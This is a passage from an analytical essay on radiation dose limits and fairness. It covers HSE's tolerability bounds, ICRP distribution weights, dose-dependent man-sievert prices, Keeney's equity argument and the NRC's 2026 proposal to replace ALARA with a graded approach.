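### Choosing a number when no dose is safe

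LNT has no threshold dose at which to set a limit, so regulators have compared radiation with other risks that people already live with. In its 1991 rule revision, the NRC set the limit for workers at 50 mSv a year so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation.

A comparison like this has to change when the risk estimate changes. A dose of 50 mSv carried a risk of about 1 in 1,200 at the 1983 figure of 1.65% per sievert, but 1 in 400 at 5% per sievert. The ICRP lowered its limit to an average of 20 mSv in 1990, which brought the risk back to about 1 in 1,000. The NRC knew of that recommendation but kept 50 mSv, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2026 it proposed keeping that limit again. Fortune (2026) reports that Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements,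 named keeping the 50 mSv limit as one of her concerns about the proposal.

The most explicit reasoning about such numbers comes from Britain. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk if they put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

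HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applies this distinction to all kinds of hazards. It treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers in all but exceptional groups, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for either group, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Between the upper and lower bounds, whoever creates the risk must make it as low as reasonably practicable, which is the British counterpart of ALARA.

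At a risk of 5% per sievert, the three bounds correspond to 20 mSv, 2 mSv and 0.02 mSv a year. The first is the ICRP's limit for workers, and the second is twice its limit for the public. These conversions treat a cancer decades from now as equal to a fatal accident this year. HSE acknowledged in 1988 that the comparison is imperfect, because radiation mostly shortens lives instead of ending them suddenly.

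The bounds come from risks people already tolerate. The most endangered groups in industries such as mining faced a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carried a risk of 1 in 100, and gas explosions and fires at home about 1 in a million. But the fact that people tolerate a risk doesn't show that they ought to have to bear it. Miners, for example, may have tolerated theirs because there was no other work. HSE says that its upper bounds reflect international agreements and were meant for the activities that are hardest to control.

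It also says that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. Some workers in each industry ran much higher risks, but these averages are far below the limit for workers. HSE's bound for the public would not constrain the AI dispatcher in the two-route example. Sending every truck along Route A exposes residents there to a yearly risk of 40 in a million, and the bound is 100 in a million. Somebody would have to choose a tighter cap for that fleet to protect the residents.

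French reactors show a similar gap. In 2020, 75% of their exposed workers received less than 1 mSv, the limit for the public, according to ASN, the nuclear regulator at the time. The 20 mSv limit for workers cannot by itself explain doses that low.

HSE also caps the risk of accidents that could kill many people at once. Suppose a chemical plant has an accident once in 2,000 years on average, and each time the gas kills 50 of the 1,000 people living around it, with the wind determining which 50. Each resident has a 1 in 40,000 risk of being killed each year, well below the bound for the public. HSE would still call the plant intolerable, because it does not want an accident that kills 50 or more people to have a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000. A cap on each person's risk treats this plant the same as one that causes the same number of deaths one at a time.

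### Why workers may receive more than the public

The ICRP allows a worker twenty times as much dose as a member of the public, and HSE allows ten times as much risk. A plant may therefore expose a welder who repairs its pipes to a risk that it could not impose on the family across the road. If everyone deserves protection from excessive risk, it is hard to see why the welder should get so much less than the family.

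Biology accounts for little of the difference. The ICRP estimates total detriment at 4.2% per sievert for adults and 5.7% for a population that includes children, so an adult worker is only about a quarter less vulnerable than the average member of that population. Monitoring is a somewhat better reason for the difference, since an employer can measure a worker's dose and intervene, while the neighbors' doses are estimates.

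The main defense is that workers consent to the risk and are paid for it. HSE argued in 1988 that people accept larger risks for a personal benefit such as a wage than they will let others impose on them. The ICRP's rule for pregnancy fits this reasoning, since a fetus neither consents nor earns a wage. Once a worker declares that she is pregnant, the dose to the fetus should stay below about 1 mSv, which gives it roughly the same protection as a member of the public.

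Pay can justify a higher risk only if it compensates for that risk. At the NRC's value of $520,000 per man-sievert, a worker who receives 20 mSv in a year bears a risk worth $10,400, while one who receives 1.2 mSv, the 2018 average at American boiling-water reactors, bears a risk worth about $620. A $620 premium could plausibly go unnoticed in a salary, but a $10,400 premium should be visible in the wages of the most exposed workers.

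Consent also requires a real alternative. Lallier described the French workers with the highest doses as mostly low-skilled employees of contractors who could not take their services elsewhere. Between 15% and 20% of contractors' staff had insecure jobs, and more than half of them did nuclear service work with high exposure, such as decontamination and scaffolding. He also cited a confidential EDF survey in which 84% of subcontractors' employees wanted to leave the industry. Lallier was speaking for a union that wanted the limit cut to a third or a quarter, so his account is not neutral. But if it is roughly right, consent counts for least among the people who receive most of the dose. Consent can justify a higher limit for workers than for the public, but it doesn't show why the limit should be ten or twenty times higher.

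### Spreading the dose

A plant that can't lower the dose from a job can divide that dose among more workers. Suppose the work of repairing a pump gives a total dose of 60 mSv, however many workers share it, and each worker receives another 2 mSv on the way in and out. The table shows the effect of tightening the cap on each worker's dose.

| Cap on each worker | Workers needed | Dose to each worker | Collective dose (man-millisieverts) |
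|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 62 mSv | 62 |
| 20 mSv | 4 | 17 mSv | 68 |
| 10 mSv | 8 | 9.5 mSv | 76 |
| 5 mSv | 20 | 5 mSv | 100 |

With the tightest cap, nobody's risk of fatal cancer exceeds 1 in 4,000, compared with about 1 in 320 for the lone worker. But the collective dose and the expected number of cancers rise by more than 60%, and they rise further if the added workers know the job less well and take longer. Optimization discourages adding workers because it counts each additional person's dose, so a plant that also has to optimize has a reason to look for shielding or a robot before it hires more people.

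By Lallier's account, subcontractors in France had received 80% of the doses in nuclear power for about twenty years. In 2004, according to official French figures reported in the HESA Newsletter, employees of subcontractors and of general industry made up 26% of monitored workers but received over half of the collective dose. Subcontractors who worked on outages had the highest average doses in the nuclear sector, about 5 mSv a year. None of the plant operator's own employees exceeded 20 mSv that year.

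This shifted dose to other people without raising France's collective dose, which the nuclear industry had been reducing since the end of the 1990s. A limit that applies equally to everyone permits such a shift as long as each subcontractor stays below it. To detect it, a regulator has to compare doses between groups of workers, which requires individual records that also show each worker's employer.

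### The limit as a target

An operator who faces only a limit has no reason to go far below it. Lallier saw a hint of this in the French doses, where he said the number of workers at or above the limit had fallen sharply while the number between 10 and 15 mSv had risen. He gave no figures, and the same pattern would appear if the plants had simply reduced their highest doses a little.

EDF had set an internal ceiling of 18 mSv, according to ASNR, which has since replaced ASN. Nobody had exceeded 20 mSv since 2001, or 18 mSv since September 2005. A ceiling slightly below the legal limit leaves a margin for unexpected doses, but it gives a manager little reason to worry about a worker at 17 mSv.

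More recent doses are mostly well below the limit, at least at EDF's plants, which also have to follow ALARA. In EDF's figures for 2023, published by ASN, about 45,000 workers had a recorded dose. Three-quarters of them received less than 1 mSv, 153 received between 10 and 15 mSv, and none received more.

### Patients

A CT scan of the abdomen gives a patient about 10 mSv, ten times the yearly limit for the public. If that limit applied to patients, a hospital could not scan someone with suspected internal bleeding. The risk of fatal cancer from the scan is about 1 in 2,000, while the bleeding could kill the patient within hours. Radiotherapy is an even clearer case, because it is meant to give a tumor enough radiation to destroy it.

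The ICRP sets no dose limits or constraints for patients because such restrictions "would often do more harm than good", according to its *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007). The patient bears the risk and gets the benefit, so a doctor can weigh the two directly for that person. The doctor has to justify the procedure for that patient and then use no more radiation than the task requires. Hospitals also compare their usual dose for each type of examination with a diagnostic reference level and look for the cause if theirs is regularly higher. A patient who needs a higher dose can still have it.

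The exception covers only people exposed for the sake of their own health. The ICRP recommends constraints for volunteers in medical research, whose exposure may mainly benefit others, and for people who comfort or care for a patient. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US NRC has proposed a limit of 20 mSv per course of treatment for a caregiver and 5 mSv for other members of the public.

Young children of a patient who has received radioactive treatment fit neither group well. They benefit from being close to their parent but cannot consent to the risk. Cooper and colleagues recommend letting such a child receive more than 1 mSv in a single year, provided that someone has explicitly weighed the benefit to the child and the dose over five years stays within 5 mSv.

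## Charging more for risk on the highly exposed: a middle way between a sum and a cap

A worker who receives 19 mSv in a year and a colleague who receives 2 mSv both comply with the ICRP's limit. Sparing either of them a millisievert lowers the collective dose by the same amount. A planner who would rather help the first worker can add a distribution weight, an extra charge for risk to people who already bear much of it. The optional β term in the ICRP's Publication 37 is one such charge, and several utilities have used simpler versions.

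### The β term

In the basic ALARA calculation, the cost of the detriment is α*S*, the collective dose times a price. The fuller formula is

$$Y = \alpha S + \beta \sum_j N_j f_j(H_j).$$

Here the planner sorts the exposed people into groups with similar doses. Group $j$ has $N_j$ people with an average dose of $H_j$. The function $f_j$ converts that dose into an amount of harm per person beyond the expected cancers, and β is the price of one unit of that harm. As before, the planner minimizes the cost of protection plus $Y$, within the dose limits.

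The effect depends on the shape of $f$. If $f$ were proportional to dose and the same for every group, the second term would be a multiple of the collective dose, and raising $α$ would have the same effect. If $f$ rises faster than dose, spreading the same collective dose more evenly lowers the cost. For example, with $f(H) = H^2$, two people at 12 and 4 mSv contribute 144 + 16 = 160 units, while the same two at 11 and 5 mSv contribute 121 + 25 = 146. A small reduction in one person's dose is worth $α + βf′(H)$ per unit, where $f′$ is the slope of $f$, so each unit of reduction is worth more when the person's dose is higher.

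Under LNT, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so the ICRP pointed to other kinds of harm as reasons for $f$ to rise faster. People worry about their exposure, and their aversion to a risk may grow faster than the risk itself. Workers near a limit also face restrictions on what they can do, and their managers worry that somebody will exceed it. The ICRP expected these harms to be negligible at doses well below the limits, so it thought α*S* alone would often be a good approximation. It also mentioned that some people care less about each further dose the more risk they already run. For them $f$ would flatten out, and the formula would favor concentrating dose on the people who already have most of it.

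So the term began mainly as a way to count anxiety and inconvenience. The ICRP left it out of all its worked examples.

### Ten workers or fifty

Suppose a plant can do a job in two ways that cost the same. Ten specialists can do it and receive 10 mSv each, or fifty workers can take short turns and receive 2.4 mSv each. The second way gives a higher collective dose because more people have to walk in and out. The planner counts the part of each person's dose above 5 mSv twice, which means setting β equal to α and letting $f(H)$ be that part.

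| Option | Collective dose (man-millisieverts) | Part of it above 5 mSv per person | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers at 10 mSv | **100** | 50 | 150 |
| Fifty workers at 2.4 mSv | 120 | 0 | **120** |

A planner who minimizes the plain sum picks the ten specialists, while one who minimizes the weighted total picks the fifty workers. If each mSv above 5 gets an extra weight of *k*, the specialists' weighted total is 100 + 50*k*, and the planner picks the fifty workers whenever *k* is above 0.4. Doubling the weight (*k* = 1) is therefore more than enough to reverse the choice.

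The fairer option adds 20 man-millisieverts to the collective dose, or about one more case of serious harm for every thousand such jobs, but each worker's risk is about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 2,000. The result depends on where the extra charge starts. If it started at 10 mSv instead of 5, neither option would incur it, and the planner would choose the ten specialists again.

### Prices that rise with dose

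As far as Andresz and colleagues could find, no utility has ever reported a value of β in the international surveys. Utilities that want to favor their most exposed workers make α itself depend on dose. Many of them could draw on work at CEPN, a French research center on radiation protection. Schneider, Schieber, Eeckhoudt and colleagues (1997), in *Economics of Radiation Protection*, used the economics of uncertainty to value protection by its effect on the dispersion of doses as well as on their total. In the form that Lee, Suh and colleagues give in *The Monetary Value of the Man-Sv for Korean NPP Radiation Workers*, the price is

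$$\alpha(d) = \begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{base}} & \text{if } d < d_0\\[2pt] \alpha_{\text{base}}\,(d/d_0)^a & \text{if } d \ge d_0\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is a worker's annual dose, $d_0$ is the dose at which the price starts to rise, and the exponent $a$ sets how steeply it rises. CEPN's exponents go from 1.2 for doses of 1 to 5 mSv up to 1.75 for the highest doses. With $d_0$ at 1 mSv, a millisievert avoided for someone at 20 mSv is then worth about 190 times the base price.

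Lee and colleagues, who worked for the South Korean nuclear utility, took their exponents from a 2010 survey of 2,157 workers about radiation. Their base price of about $46 per man-millisievert came from wages lost to cancer. For a worker at 15 mSv, the exponent was 1.65, so they multiplied the base price by 15 to the power of 1.65, or about 87, which gives nearly $4,000 per man-millisievert. The table compares their schedule with four that Andresz and colleagues collected.

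| Organization | Price per man-millisievert avoided, by individual dose | Highest price divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| EDF, France, 2002 | €650 at 1–10 mSv, €1,300 at 10–16 mSv, €1,800 at 16–20 mSv | 2.8 |
| Leibstadt plant, Switzerland | €273 at 1–10 mSv, then a straight line up to €2,730 at 20 mSv | 10 |
| Slovak regulator | €33 below a tenth of the limit, €50 up to three-tenths, €200 above that, €660 at 20–50 mSv | 20 |
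| Lee and colleagues' proposal, South Korea | $46 below 1 mSv, $210 at 1–5 mSv, $1,075 at 5–10 mSv, $3,977 at 10–20 mSv, $8,370 above 20 mSv | About 180 |
| Tokyo Electric Power, at Fukushima | €44.50 at about 1 mSv, €445 at 1–5 mSv, €890 at 5–10 mSv, €4,450 at 10–20 mSv, €8,900 above 20 mSv | 200 |

These organizations agree that the price should rise, but not on how much. In the example of the ten and the fifty, if the ten workers stay just under 10 mSv, every dose falls within EDF's first band, so EDF's schedule would not have changed the choice, but Fukushima's would have. The South Korean utility still had no price of its own in 2017.

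A flat price is just as common. Half of the utilities that answered the 2017 survey directly used one, and so does the NRC. Some countries have discounted small doses instead of charging more for large ones. According to Baum's 1994 review for the NRC, most countries at that time priced dose 7 to 10 times lower when individuals received less than about 1 mSv a year, on the assumption that society worries less about very small risks.

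To apply a rising price, a planner has to predict each worker's dose, which is hard because a worker's annual dose depends on earlier jobs and keeps changing. Some utilities therefore use a simpler measure, which can miss the highly exposed workers the higher price is meant to protect. Fukushima's price depends on the average dose for the task. If nine workers receive 2 mSv each and the tenth receives 22 mSv, the average is 4 mSv and the price is €445, although one worker is in the €8,900 band. The Krško plant in Slovenia charges €1,000 for jobs with a collective dose below 50 man-millisieverts and €2,600 for larger ones, so a job that gives two welders 20 mSv each gets a lower price than one that gives a hundred people 0.6 mSv each. At the American utility Exelon, plants in the worst quarter of an industry ranking use a price four times as high as those in the best quarter, whatever doses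 their individual workers receive.

EDF has given up its rising schedule. In 1992 it introduced three prices, based on an aversion to the dispersion of risk, which rose sharply as a worker's dose approached the limit (Berthet, Boussard and colleagues, *Valeurs de référence de l'unité de dose collective professionnelle*, 1992). In March 2020 it adopted its present single price of €4,500, with a higher one allowed if a project has other benefits for radiation protection. The reasons for the change include the ICRP's revised risk figures, a comparison with prices abroad and EDF's own experience with the old system (Jobert, Descamps and colleagues, *La nouvelle valeur monétaire de référence de l'Homme.Sievert à Électricité de France*, 2021).

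Falling doses had also left the schedule with little effect. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* gives an average of 0.96 mSv for its own and its contractors' workers, which is below the first band. By 2023 hardly anyone received more than 10 mSv, and nobody reached the top band. The new price is also two and a half times the old top rate. It therefore justifies at least as much protection for EDF's most exposed workers as before, but no longer gives them priority over their colleagues.

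### What people would pay to lower their own risk

It seems natural to defend rising prices by saying that people in greater danger would pay more to reduce it. CEPN's own researchers checked this and found the opposite. Eeckhoudt, Schieber and colleagues (1999), in *Monetary Value of the Man-Sievert for Public Exposure Versus Worker Exposure*, used the standard economic model of choice under risk. A person has wealth $W$, which includes a monetary value for life itself, and loses $L$ of it if radiation causes a cancer, with probability $p$. The utility of wealth, $U$, rises more and more slowly, so an extra franc matters more to someone who has less. Economists call such a person risk-averse. For a small reduction in $p$, the most that the person would pay per unit of risk is

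$$v(p) = \frac{U(W) - U(W-L)}{p\,U'(W-L) + (1-p)\,U'(W)}.$$

The numerator, the utility lost to cancer, is the same whatever the initial risk. The denominator, how much an extra franc is worth to the person on average, rises with $p$ because a person who is more likely to suffer the loss is more likely to need the money. People at higher risk would therefore pay slightly less for the same reduction in risk.

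Eeckhoudt and colleagues found only a tiny difference between what a person at low risk and a person at high risk would pay to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000. They compared a member of the public who receives 0.1 mSv a year for 75 years, a lifetime risk of 4 in 10,000, with a worker who receives 5 mSv a year for a whole career, a risk of 1 in 100. With wealth of 6 million francs, a loss of 2 million and a logarithmic utility function, the member of the public would pay 243 francs and the worker 242. Across the four degrees of risk aversion they tried, the member of the public would pay between 0.2% and 2% more. A rival model, in which people distort probabilities instead of the value of money, gave a result in the same direction.

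Compensation widens the gap. A French nuclear worker who develops a radiation-induced cancer can receive compensation, but a neighbor of the plant can't. If compensation covers half to three-quarters of the loss, the neighbor would pay two to six times as much as the worker for the same reduction. A planner who went by willingness to pay alone would therefore charge more for dose to the public, even though the public receives lower doses.

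The direction of the basic result depends on assuming that money matters more to people after they develop cancer. It could matter less, especially if the cancer soon kills them, and then people at higher risk would pay more. But this effect is too small to justify the price schedules. Even if money became worthless after cancer, the formula implies that the worker would pay only about 1% more than the neighbor. EDF's top price was 2.8 times its lowest, and Fukushima's is 200 times.

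Eeckhoudt and colleagues saw that their result seemed to contradict the rising prices CEPN had developed for workers. They replied that protecting workers also aims to reduce the spread of doses within the group. Many measures at a plant lower some workers' doses by raising others', and a rising price discourages a planner from concentrating dose on a few people. A filter on a chimney, by contrast, reduces all the neighbors' doses in the same proportion. An AI dispatcher choosing between two routes is more like the plant, because it moves risk from one street to another.

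This reply is reasonable, but it changes the justification for the weight. A planner who uses such a weight is judging how people should share a risk, and can't present the weight as what the exposed people would themselves pay for. The anxiety the ICRP had in mind may add something, and the Korean survey suggests that workers' aversion grows with dose. But the survey asked how workers perceive radiation, which is weak support for a price 180 times as high.

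### Fair shares and the chance of a disaster

If the weight is meant to promote equity, it can conflict with the common aim of avoiding accidents that kill several people at once. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that equity and avoiding such accidents conflict if only the number of deaths counts.

Two options affect two people's risk of dying. In the equal option, each person has a 10% risk, and the risks are independent. In the unequal option, one person has a 20% risk and the other has none. Both options have 0.2 expected deaths, but the chances of zero, one or two deaths differ.

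| Option | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Unequal: 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The equal option brings a 1% chance that both people die. It also makes it 1 percentage point more likely that nobody dies. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ for how good it is that zero, one or two people die. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers the equal option only if

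$$0.81u_0 + 0.18u_1 + 0.01u_2 > 0.80u_0 + 0.20u_1,$$

which simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 > u_1.$$

This inequality describes a preference for a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death. The condition is the same whatever the percentages. If the equal option gives each person a risk of $p$, and the unequal one gives them $p + e$ and $p - e$, then equality raises the chances of zero and two deaths by $e^2$ each and lowers the chance of exactly one by $2e^2$. So anyone who prefers equal risks for even one such pair, and cares only about the number of deaths, must prefer the coin toss. Keeney calls this attitude "risk prone". A person averse to catastrophes would prefer the one certain death.

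Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified member of a group of *N* with an independent 1 in *N* risk of death for each member. In a group of 1,000, the independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Most people's answers showed an aversion to catastrophes, contrary to what Keeney's condition for equity requires.

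These people need not have been indifferent to equity, though. Everyone in the group has a risk of 1 in *N* under both options, so equal sharing of risk is no reason to choose either. Keeney's argument ties equity to the coin toss only because it assumes that an option's value depends only on the number of deaths. That assumption should be dropped, as Keeney himself did in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985). The utility function in that paper includes the number of deaths, how equally people shared the risk beforehand (ex ante equity) and how equally the deaths fall (ex post equity). *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1985) combines the same three elements to rank options.

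A simple version shows how this removes the conflict. Suppose a planner minimizes the sum of the expected deaths, $c$ times the chance that both people die, and $b$ times the sum of the squared individual risks. The total is $0.2 + 0.01c + 0.02b$ for the equal option and $0.2 + 0.04b$ for the unequal one, so the planner chooses the equal option if $b$ is more than half of $c$. The same planner still prefers one certain death, with each person equally likely to be the victim, to independent 50% risks for both. Individual risks are the same in those two cases, so the $b$ term doesn't affect the choice, and the $c$ term penalizes the independent risks because both people could die.

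Even then, not every attractive principle can be kept. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, examined several axioms for comparing such options and worked out which are compatible. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, found that ex ante and ex post aims are easier to respect together when each person either lives or dies and the risks are independent than in the general case.

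The β term avoids Keeney's assumption because $f$ depends on each person's dose, not on how many people eventually die. For routine radiation, the chance of two people dying hardly matters. If two workers receive 10 mSv each, each has a 1 in 2,000 risk of dying from it, and the chance that both do is 1 in 4 million. The chance of multiple deaths matters far more where one accident can kill everyone on a street. HSE sets separate caps on individual risk and on large accidents, so it doesn't have to weigh the two concerns against each other.

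### Weights compared with caps

A distribution weight penalizes a high dose but can't rule it out. In the pump repair, the workers share 60 mSv and each receives another 2 mSv. With *n* workers the collective dose is 60 + 2*n*, and up to twenty workers the part above 5 mSv each is 60 − 3*n*. Suppose the planner adds a penalty of *k* for each man-millisievert of that part. Each additional worker then adds 2 man-millisieverts to the collective dose and takes 3*k* off the penalty. If *k* is slightly below two-thirds, the total is lowest with one worker, who receives 62 mSv. If *k* is slightly above two-thirds, it is lowest with twenty workers at 5 mSv each. No value of *k* makes four or eight workers the single best choice.

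A smoother penalty gives results between those of a sum and a cap. If the planner adds 0.05 times the square of each worker's dose in millisieverts to the total dose, nine workers is best, at about 8.7 mSv each. But the planner chose that weight for this particular job. If each worker received 4 mSv on the way in and out instead of 2, the same weight would lead to six workers at 14 mSv each. A cap of 10 mSv would hold in both cases, and a worker could know it in advance without knowing the plant's costs.

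A cap does nothing to spread risk among people whose doses are below it. A cap of 10 mSv permits both ten workers at 10 mSv and fifty at 2.4 mSv, and a planner who minimizes the sum within that cap picks the ten. The cap is also abrupt, because it forbids a dose of 10.1 mSv while one of 10 mSv carries no extra penalty, although the risks differ by only 5 in a million. If the last 0.1 mSv is very expensive to avoid, a weight on high doses lets the planner spend the money where it would do more good.

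A cap is an extreme weight, with an $f$ that is zero up to the cap and infinite above it. Lagrange multipliers also connect the two, by assigning a weight to a cap. Under Publication 37, a planner can use a moderate weight below the limit and keep the limit as well. Researchers have tried similar terms for equality and for the worst-off person in self-driving car software. In the repair job, a limit of 20 mSv rules out crews of one, two or three, whatever the weight. The weight then determines the choice between four workers at 17 mSv each and a larger, less exposed crew.

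## Keeping the caps and dropping the optimization: two proposals

If a 20 mSv limit were the only rule, the managers of the pump repair could send four workers at 17 mSv each without trying to reduce the total dose. Roger Clarke, then chairman of the ICRP, proposed moving radiation protection toward such a system in 1999, and the NRC did so in 2026. Both proposals keep caps on individual dose but weaken the duty to reduce the total.

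### Clarke's controllable dose

Clarke wanted to base the system on "controllable dose", the dose that one person receives from one source and that somebody can reasonably reduce. A regulator would look at the most exposed person. If the source posed little enough risk to that person, it would pose even less to everyone else, so society would be protected too and the regulator would not need to add up everyone's doses.

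The proposal addressed real complaints. Clarke later presented ICRP's *The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection*, a memorandum on the recommendations then planned for 2005. It says the use of collective dose led to "seriously misleading predictions of deaths". It also reports nearly 30 different caps on doses from single sources, spread over ten publications and justified in six ways. A system built around the most exposed person would have been much easier to explain.

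But protecting each person doesn't limit the total. If $n$ people each receive at most $c$, the collective dose can be as high as $nc$. The ICRP's maximum constraint for public exposure from one source was then 0.3 mSv a year. Under LNT, a source that gives this dose to 200 people causes 0.003 expected cancer deaths a year, and one that gives it to 2 million people causes 30. The most exposed person faces the same risk in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at that person would treat the two sources alike.

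Caps on single sources also don't limit the total dose that builds up from many of them. Some radioactive materials spread around the world and last for centuries. Suppose each year of running a reactor commits the world to 10 man-sieverts, spread over the future. A fleet of 1,000 reactors that runs for long enough will eventually deliver 10,000 man-sieverts every year, or 0.001 mSv to each of 10 billion people. With 100,000 reactors, everyone would receive 0.1 mSv a year, even if each reactor met its own constraint. The ICRP had used collective dose to limit this build-up, and it conceded in the memorandum that a major expansion of nuclear power might require a similar procedure again.

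The idea went through years of consultation, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and other bodies objected. In the memorandum the ICRP still held that protecting the individual from a source also protects society from it, but it added "a further duty to reduce doses" below the constraint wherever that is feasible and practicable, even if the risk is already small. LNT gives a reason for such a duty, and the ICRP kept both LNT and the duty in Publication 103 in 2007.

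Collective dose was also kept, with the advice to break it down by who receives the dose and when. If a planner gives every part the same weight, the parts add up to the original single sum.

### The American order and the NRC's answer

The American proposal began with an order President Trump issued on May 23, 2025, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The aim was to raise the country's nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Trump told the commission to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead, meaning fixed numbers that a plant either meets or exceeds. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order faulted the current model for lacking a "sound scientific basis".

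McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC released its own proposal to eliminate ALARA on July 1, 2026, and took comments until August 31. It must respond to the significant comments before it can issue a final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. It appears not to have issued one by early December.

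The NRC rejected some of what the president had asked it to consider. It looked at a "go/no-go" system, in which an operator's main duty would be to stay below the limits, and concluded that the science doesn't support it. Such a system would need a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and nobody has established one. The NRC also found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use in regulation, so it kept the linear model and turned to ALARA.

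The NRC argues that ALARA no longer has a stopping point in practice. The word "reasonably" is meant to limit how much a plant must do, but inspectors and operators came to expect that every available way to reduce dose should be used, however small the benefit. In 2021 the commission rejected petitions to abolish ALARA on the grounds that the rule requires only reasonable measures. It stands by that description but now says that practice has departed from it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered just clarifying "reasonably" but decided that this would not settle the matter.

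### The graded approach

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which duties become stricter as doses pass fixed thresholds. The table lists its main examples, some of which would be in guidance rather than in the rule itself.

| Who is exposed | Expected dose in a year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Above 1 mSv | The employer must train them |
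| Workers | Above 5 mSv | The employer must monitor each person's dose |
| Workers | Above 50 mSv | The employer must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Public | Below 0.25 mSv | The operator need not analyze further reductions |
| Public | 0.25 to 1 mSv | The operator can compare the cost of reductions with their benefit |
| Public | Above 1 mSv | The operator needs the NRC's approval |

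American employers already have to provide the training and the monitoring, neither of which lowers anyone's dose by itself. Under the proposed definition, the whole scheme's only purpose is to provide reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the limit. The NRC says that reducing public doses below the limit isn't in itself necessary for health and safety, and is meant to keep a margin. In an ALARA calculation, by contrast, each millisievert avoided counts as a benefit in its own right.

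Some optimization would remain. The guidance would let a plant decline any protective measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. This is the α calculation with a published value of α, and it provides the stopping point that the NRC says ALARA lacks. But the guidance presents the calculation as one acceptable method among others, and for the public it applies only at 0.25 mSv and above.

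This threshold can require analysis at the wrong sites. Suppose a site exposes 100,000 people to 0.2 mSv each per year. The collective dose is 20 man-sieverts, or about one expected cancer death a year under LNT. A filter that costs $1 million a year and halves the dose would avoid 10 man-sieverts, worth $5.2 million at the NRC's price, but the operator would not have to consider it. A second site exposes ten people to 0.3 mSv each per year. Removing all of that dose would be worth $1,560 a year, yet this operator would have to do an analysis or comply some other way.

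The first site is an extreme case, since most of a real plant's neighbors receive a far lower dose than the most exposed person. But the threshold depends only on that person's dose, so, like Clarke's proposal, it doesn't account for anyone else's.

One could accept LNT and still hold that 0.25 mSv a year is too little to regulate. The NRC calculates that 70 years at that dose would add about 0.09 percentage points to a 20% lifetime risk of dying of cancer. Whether that added risk is acceptable is a judgment, and other bodies have set much lower thresholds. One year at 0.25 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 80,000, more than ten times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. In the memorandum, the ICRP treated protection as already optimized only if the most exposed person received less than about 0.01 mSv a year.

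### Looser caps

The proposal keeps the numerical radiation dose limits but adds ways to exceed them. In an NRC press release, chairman Ho Nieh said, "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged."

For workers, an employer could plan a "dose limit extension" of up to twice the annual limit, or 100 mSv, using allowance left over from earlier years. The total over five years would have to stay within 250 mSv, compared with the ICRP's five-year limit of 100 mSv. A worker who received 5 mSv in each of the last four years would have 230 mSv left, and could receive 100 mSv this year and another 100 mSv next year. Each 100 mSv dose carries a 1 in 200 risk of fatal cancer.

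The NRC reasons that annual limits are a lifetime total divided by year, so a high year does little harm if the longer average holds. Under LNT this is sound for cancer, because the risk depends on the sum of a person's doses. But it lets an employer use a worker's low past doses to justify a high dose later. Existing rules already allow 100 mSv in a year as a "planned special exposure". That procedure requires the worker's lifetime dose history and caps the special doses over a lifetime, and the NRC has no record of anyone using it since its introduction in 1991.

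An extension can even reduce the collective dose. With a limit of 50 mSv, the pump repair takes two workers, who each receive 32 mSv, for a collective dose of 64 man-millisieverts. With an extension, one worker could do the repair alone and receive 62 mSv. The collective dose would fall by 3%, but that worker's risk would nearly double.

Operators can already apply for a public dose limit above 1 mSv a year, up to 5 mSv. The NRC would remove the 5 mSv ceiling and decide case by case. It expects to approve higher limits mainly for short periods or small populations, because a given dose has a larger potential effect on health when more people receive it. The commission therefore still needs collective-dose reasoning to decide when to relax a cap.

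The NRC would also delete a rule that keeps the dose in places open to the public below 0.02 mSv in any one hour, arguing that the annual limit makes it redundant. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency officials, objects in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that an inspector can check the hourly figure with an instrument, whereas the annual dose depends on assumptions about how long people stay. Dropping such a rule is odd in a reform meant to replace judgment with clear numbers.

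### Cost and ambiguity

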